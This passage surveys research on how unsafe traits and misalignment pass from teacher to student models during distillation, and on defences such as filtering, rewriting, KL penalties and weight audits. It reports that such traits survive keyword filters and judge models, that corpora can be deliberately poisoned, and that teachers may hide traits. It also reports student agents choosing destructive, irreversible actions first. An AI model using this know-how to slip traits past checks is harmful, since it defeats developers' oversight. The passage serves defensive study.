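Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested content filters on a trait that consists of actions. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 150 tasks in which deletion is the right response, such as dealing with an account that posts spam. This teacher wrote 400 short plans for harmless tasks, such as recording the results of a load test. A filter discarded every plan that matched any of 25 word patterns, from "delete" to "scrub", or named a destructive tool. They then trained a copy of the original model on the remaining plans.

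The student then faced 100 ambiguous tasks, such as an account with unusual login activity, in which it could destroy something or take a reversible step. It chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the untrained model. Part of this increase came from a habit of committing to one action at once, which control students also learned from teachers without the bias. A control student whose teacher was fine-tuned on the same 150 tasks with reversible tools chose a destructive action first in 6.9% of trials, and one whose teacher was fine-tuned on random harmless tasks did so in 16.4%. When the agents could look things up before acting, the controls' rate fell to about 5%, while the biased teacher's student still chose a destructive action first in 24.9% of episodes.

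Next, a language model checked the filtered plans, with instructions to reject any doubtful ones. It rejected one plan in 1,200, and transfer did not fall. Average transfer was 41.8% with this check and 35.5% without it, but the difference means little because the three students trained without the check, which differed only in their random seeds, scored 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8%.

The filtered plans looked harmless, but a classifier that only counts words separated the biased teacher's plans from the original model's with an AUC of 1.000. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random plan from one source above a random plan from the other. The difference is mostly one of style, since the teacher's plans averaged about 9 to 14 words and the original model's about 65. Terseness can't be what carries the trait, because the control teachers wrote just as tersely without passing on a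 preference for deletion.

However, the classifier could also distinguish the biased teacher's plans from those of the teacher with reversible tools by phrasing alone, with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.88. The claim that no single text shows the trait is therefore too strong, because a plan can give a good clue to someone who has matching plans from a harmless teacher for comparison. Developers rarely have such plans, and the clue doesn't reveal what the trait is. Judged by the tools they named, the biased teacher's plans were slightly more cautious than the control's.

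The filter also changed which prompts the student was trained on. In three runs it discarded between 39% and 84% of the biased teacher's plans, but at most three of the 400 from either control teacher. It removed every plan for some prompts, leaving 22, 52 and 38 of the original 60. Which prompts remain therefore depends on the trait, and a judge that reads one plan at a time can't detect which are missing.

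Dang and colleagues found that transfer tended to be stronger when more data was filtered out, but the trend wasn't statistically significant, and a strongly biased teacher would cause both. With larger Qwen models, the filter kept most of the plans and the bias still transferred, so missing prompts can't fully explain the transfer. Developers can still prevent missing prompts from leaking the bias by replacing rejected answers with another model's instead of deleting them. Replacement also worked far better than deletion against Gemini's inherited traits.

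Some of the transfer may depend on meaning. The three Qwen2.5-7B students trained on the Llama teacher's plans chose destruction 25.5% of the time on average, up from 16.2%, although one of them fell to 3.6%.

### Faithful paraphrases

Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, gave the teacher almost no control over content. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. The teacher, GPT-4.1 nano with a system prompt about loving one animal, then paraphrased them and was told to preserve their original intent. A judge model scored the fidelity of each paraphrase from 0 to 1, and the researchers kept only those above 0.95.

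A student trained on 10,000 paraphrases from the dolphin-loving teacher named the dolphin 19.1 percentage points more often than a student of a teacher without a favourite. The gain was 11.1 points for eagles, only two or three points each for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls. The researchers also looked for telltale words. For example, "wave" occurred five times in the dolphin-loving teacher's paraphrases and once in the neutral teacher's, always in contexts such as sound waves.

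They then had the teachers paraphrase sentences that attacked their favourite animal, including one that called dolphins "vicious bullies". The preference passed about as strongly as before, with gains of 18.1 points for the dolphin and 12.8 for the eagle. A second judge and a manual check found softened or reversed criticism in seven (0.3%) of the accepted dolphin paraphrases and two of the eagle ones.

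Training on thousands of insults to dolphins did not by itself make a student like them less, though. A student trained on the neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same attacks named the dolphin 34.4% of the time, compared with 31.8% before training. The teacher's preference therefore had no negative effect to overcome, and the experiment can't show what would happen if the text expressed contrary opinions in a form that does change a student.

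Gisler and colleagues show that text can transmit a preference even when a judge has approved the meaning of every sentence. But the biased teacher produced the final text, so their result, like the tiger preference that Blank and colleagues passed on through paraphrases, shows that a biased rewriter can add a trait. Developers who want to clean a corpus need to know whether an unbiased rewriter can remove one.

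### Rewriting by a clean model

In theory the two cases are quite different. Let $P_T$ and $P_0$ be the distributions of texts from a biased and an unbiased teacher, and let $RP$ be the distribution after the same unbiased model has rewritten texts drawn from $P$. The data-processing inequality, a standard result of information theory, gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(RP_T \,\|\, RP_0) \leq \mathrm{KL}(P_T \,\|\, P_0)$$

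An unbiased rewriter usually makes the two corpora harder to tell apart, and it can't make them easier to tell apart. It replaces the teacher's wording but keeps what the teacher chose to say, so some of the difference can survive. A rewriter that shares the teacher's bias can make the corpora easier to tell apart, because it adds its own differences.

Prasanna and colleagues ran this test in their experiment with chat answers and olympiad mathematics. The Llama student, which had no instruction to love any animal, rewrote the Qwen teacher's data before learning from them. The figures are averages for owls, wolves and elephants:

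| What the clean model rewrote | Answers naming the teacher's favourite | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34% | 77% |
| Only the prompts | 22% | 78% |
| The answers, a few paragraphs at a time | 11% | 73% |
| Each answer as a whole | 5% | 53% |

Rewriting by a clean model therefore works, but the most thorough version also removed much of what the student was supposed to learn. Rewriting often made long solutions much shorter. A stronger rewriter might preserve the mathematics better, but a developer with a clean model that strong has less need for the suspect teacher.

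Rewriting only the prompts removed about a third of the preference without reducing the mathematical gains. The student still learned the teacher's original answers, but in a slightly different context from the one in which the teacher had written them. Prasanna and colleagues also tried replacing 5%, 10% or 20% of the teacher's data with the clean student's own output. That reduced the preference and the mathematical gains together, so it offered no better compromise than the unaltered data.

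Someone who poisons a corpus deliberately has a further advantage, since researchers have already shown that such data can survive both filtering and paraphrasing.

### Cleaning text when probabilities come with it

A text filter is even weaker if the developer also passes on the teacher's probabilities. The filter checks only the tokens in the text, but the student also learns from the probabilities the teacher gave to other tokens. This is how Askin and colleagues' student models could pick up misalignment even from reference solutions that no teacher had written.

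The obvious remedy is to filter the probabilities too, as Dubiński and colleagues did, by setting forbidden tokens to zero and rescaling the rest. If $F$ is the set of forbidden tokens, the student's target becomes

$$p'(v) = \frac{p_T(v)}{1 - p_T(F)} \quad \text{for } v \notin F$$

Masking applies the filter formula to single tokens instead of whole texts, and it has the same limit. The student no longer receives the probability of "bear", but the ratio between the probabilities of "flowers" and "fountain" is unchanged, and that ratio may also depend on the teacher's fondness for bears. Masking does stop open leakage, and Tang and colleagues found that this leakage accounted for most of the transfer when they removed animal names from the loss. But Dubiński and colleagues' student still learned part of the random network despite masking.

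For this reason, Prasanna and colleagues used only sampled text, not the teacher's probabilities, in their filtering test. They had a judge flag every training answer that displayed the teacher's implanted quirk. The flagged share ranged from about 0.01% of answers for one quirk to over 80% for another. They then trained students with and without the flagged answers, and the students described their teachers' quirks about equally often either way.

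### Keeping the student close to its starting point

Instead of cleaning the corpus, a developer can limit what the student takes from it. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, add a penalty for moving away from the untrained model's predictions $p_0$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \lambda(t)\, \mathrm{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p_S)$$

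The weight $\lambda$ is 1 during the first of three passes through the data and then falls steadily to zero. The method needs no knowledge of the trait, but it requires an extra run of the untrained model at every step to obtain $p_0$.

The researchers tested the penalty on five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, trained on reasoning that teachers with a favourite animal had generated for school mathematics problems. The probability of naming that animal rose by an average of 3.32 percentage points with ordinary training and 0.85 with the penalty. The penalty reduced the average gain in mathematics accuracy only slightly, from 23.0 points to 22.2. But Llama-3-8B lost 7.3 points of its mathematics gain, and Gemma 3 4B, which had acquired the strongest preferences, kept about a third of them.

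In another experiment the teacher solved the problems in French, and the student answered questions in English. This trait was in plain view, so the test was whether a student could learn the mathematics without the language. The timing of the penalty made a large difference:

| Training of Qwen2.5-1.5B | Answers in French | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5% | 29.3% |
| No penalty | 74.6% | 59.1% |
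| Penalty in the first pass only | 7.3% | 56.4% |
| Full penalty in the first pass, then fading | 5.5% | 51.8% |
| Constant penalty | 4.3% | 38.2% |
| Penalty in the last pass only | 39.1% | 42.0% |

The French figures are averaged over all of training, which puts a penalty that starts late at a disadvantage. But the late penalty also did badly on mathematics, so applying it early still looks better. Yanagisawa and colleagues don't know why the penalty works. They also could not reliably pass on misalignment in these models, so they could not test whether the penalty prevents it. Rewording the instructions around each problem, freezing some of the student's layers and stopping training early were all less effective than the penalty.

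### Remedies for a trait with a name

Liu and colleagues restrict only one kind of change. They choose a set of fixed answers and combine the student's log probabilities for them into one number, which is higher when the model behaves as it would under a prompt asking for the trait. If $d$ is the change in this number since training began, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \lambda\big[\max(0,\, d - \tau_{\text{high}})^2 + \max(0,\, \tau_{\text{low}} - d)^2\big]$$

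As long as $d$ stays between the two limits, the student trains as usual. Outside them, the penalty pushes it back.

In Qwen2.5-7B, students of a malicious teacher gave misaligned answers 29.5% of the time after ordinary training on number lists and 6.4% with the limits. The preference for owls fell from 30.7% to 1.7%, close to the untrained model's 1.1%. Accuracy in continuing the number lists, which was the students' task, hardly changed in Qwen but fell by about four points in Llama's animal experiments. A KL penalty that suppressed malicious answers equally well lowered accuracy by about 12 points. That comparison varied the penalty's strength, and a fading penalty might have reduced accuracy less. The main restriction is that the developer has to specify the trait in advance.

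Inoculation prompting has the same restriction. The developer trains the student with a system prompt that instructs it to show the unwanted trait, then removes the prompt afterwards. To see why this can work, consider an ideal case in which the teacher is an ordinary model with a prompt about loving owls, and the student is the same model with the same prompt. Their next-token probabilities are identical, so the average gradient $p_S - p_T$ is zero and the student learns nothing about owls from training. With any other prompt, some of the difference remains, and training can change the weights to reduce it.

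Prasanna and colleagues tried six training prompts that came progressively closer to naming the teacher's preference. They included meaningless filler and statements about loving animals in general, the fictional owl Hedwig, and owls. The more specific the prompt, the less of the preference the student acquired, while the gains in mathematics hardly changed. A developer who suspects only that something may be wrong with the teacher can't write such a specific prompt. Training on fewer examples, repeated more often, also suppressed the animal preference and doesn't require knowing what the preference is, but nobody has tested it on misalignment.

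### Choosing another teacher

A teacher from an unrelated model family should pass on fewer model-specific signals. Liu and colleagues tested this under conditions that favoured transfer. Qwen, Llama and Gemma teachers each wrote 40,000 number lists, and each student trained on the 10,000 lists that scored highest for the trait under its own base model. Qwen students of the malicious Qwen teacher gave misaligned answers 45.2% of the time. With lists from the malicious Llama or Gemma teacher, the rate was at most 0.4%. A preference for owls reached 29.3% in Gemma students of a Gemma teacher, but no more than 2.1% in any student of an unrelated teacher.

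Using an unrelated teacher gives much weaker protection outside number lists. Prasanna and colleagues' Llama student acquired a preference for its Qwen teacher's favourite animal. This probably happened mostly through the chat answers, since the mathematics solutions alone did not pass on a substantial preference. Larger corpora and access to probabilities also help traits pass between model families. Choosing an unrelated teacher or a narrow subject, such as mathematics, therefore reduces the risk but does not remove it.

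Askin and colleagues showed for all three channels that an aligned teacher can also repair a student that is already misaligned. Fine-tuning on aligned answers from almost any one of their 12 combinations of subject and task reduced misalignment to nearly zero, even when a different task had caused it.

Repair seems easier than damage in these models, but the conditions favoured it. The misalignment was recent, came from narrow fine-tuning and was easy to detect in tests, and the models had already been through extensive safety training. An arbitrary preference may be harder to repair because no earlier training opposes it. Good behaviour after repair also doesn't prove that the weights have lost the unwanted trait. In Lee and colleagues' unlearning experiments, students matched a well-behaved teacher but still relearned the unwanted ability quickly. Finally, a developer needs a teacher that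 really is aligned, which is hard to establish for the reasons given earlier.

### Looking for the trait in gradients and weights

Hadley and Gultepe looked for the trait before any training. They gave the original model number lists from teachers with steering vectors and computed gradients showing how its activations would have to change to predict the numbers better. In Gemma 2B, the direction of the average gradient was clearly related to the teacher's vector. Adding this average to the model's activations produced a moderate preference for the teacher's preferred animal.

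The relationship was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, and it was absent in both models for lists from teachers with a system prompt. The researchers found nothing in the activations. They already had a vector for each animal to compare with the gradients, and they doubt that they could have identified the traits without these vectors.

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, propose a method for unknown traits. They write that all earlier defences require knowledge of the trait, which isn't true of the early KL penalty, but that penalty doesn't reveal what it has suppressed. Their method needs several datasets on different subjects from one teacher. It fine-tunes a copy of the same base model on each and compares the resulting weight changes $\Delta_j$. A skill such as summarising news should matter much more for some datasets than for others,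 while a love of owls should affect all of them about equally. With $\bar\Delta$ the average weight change and $S$ the covariance of the changes across datasets, the estimated direction of the trait is

$$\hat{u} \propto S^{-1}\bar{\Delta}$$

Suppose three datasets move the weights by 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 in the trait's direction, and by 1, 7 and 7 in the direction of a useful skill. The average change is (1, 5), which points mostly towards the skill. The variances are 0.0067 and 8, and the two movements are uncorrelated, so multiplying by $S^{-1}$ divides each average by its variance. The result is (150, 0.6), which points almost exactly in the trait's direction.

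The researchers tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B with ten kinds of carrier data, including lists of names, lists of minerals and summaries of news stories. They calculated the direction from nine datasets and removed it from the student trained on the tenth. In their owl and butterfly examples, there was always a removal strength that eliminated the preference without harming the student's performance on its task.

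Changing the weights along the direction by several times the amount needed for removal made the model mention the animal even in reply to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. The model also mentioned the animal when asked for its least favourite one, so the direction may partly represent the animal's name rather than a liking for it.

The calculation always produces a direction, even when no trait exists. A harmless habit that affects all of a teacher's writing, such as a cheerful tone, would be just as consistent across datasets as a harmful one, so someone still has to interpret the result. Egan and colleagues tested only animal preferences in one model with low-rank LoRA, and each teacher had the same system prompt for every task. A trait that appears only in certain situations would violate the main assumption.

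### Testing the student itself

The table sets these measures side by side, with the main result for each.

| Measure | Signal it targets | Evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter and judge | Open references to the trait | Destructive choices still at 35.5%, against 1.2% before training | Accepted texts keep their relative frequencies |
| Rewriting by a clean model | The teacher's wording | Animal preference down from 34% to 5% | Mathematics accuracy down from 77% to 53% |
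| Masking tokens | Open leakage through probabilities | Part of the random-network skill still passed | Remaining tokens keep their ratios |
| Early KL penalty | All movement away from the original model | Average preference gain down from 3.32 to 0.85 points | No test on misalignment |
| Limit on drift | One known trait | Malicious answers down from 29.5% to 6.4% | Trait must be specified |
| Inoculation prompting | One known trait | Weaker animal preference at no cost in mathematics | Vague prompts do little |
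| Unrelated teacher | Model-specific signals | Malicious answers at most 0.4%, against 45.2% | Traits can cross in prose and large corpora |
| Retraining with an aligned teacher | Misaligned behaviour from any source | Close to the original level | Requires a teacher known to be aligned |
| Gradient audit | Known candidate directions | Clear match for steered teachers in Gemma | Nothing for prompted teachers |
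| Comparison of weight changes | Unknown traits common to all tasks | Animal preferences found and removed | Several datasets needed; one model tested |

Since none of these measures can guarantee that a corpus is clean, a developer also has to test a student trained on the whole corpus. A small sample may pass on little of a trait that would be obvious after training on the full corpus. For example, Dubiński and colleagues' backdoor took millions of lists to appear through sampled text. Developers usually do the full training run anyway, so the extra work is training a control student on the same amount of text from another teacher.

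The control is useful because training can change preferences even when the teacher has none. Yanagisawa and colleagues found that the more often a model named an animal before training, the more that rate fluctuated during training on neutral data (a correlation of 0.83 for reasoning and 0.87 for number lists). Some preferences also rose sharply during training and then subsided, so testing only the final model can miss them. Dang and colleagues' spread from 8.8% to 59.8% is a reason to repeat the training with different random seeds when resources allow.

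How a model is tested can matter as much as the size of the corpus. In Egan and colleagues' study, student models trained on reasoning showed little of their teacher's preference when asked for a favourite animal in the usual way, but more when the question also told them to reason. In Dang and colleagues' study, the controls looked biased until they could investigate before acting. An audit should therefore include both prompts that resemble the training data and prompts that resemble how people will use the model.

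If a student misbehaves once in a thousand replies, a tester needs about 3,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Random questions also won't uncover a trait that depends on an unusual trigger. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model produced the data and testing that model directly, which makes sense because teachers usually show a trait more strongly than their students. But a teacher may have learned to hide the trait, as the teacher in Prasanna and colleagues' study had, and in that case its students may show it more openly.
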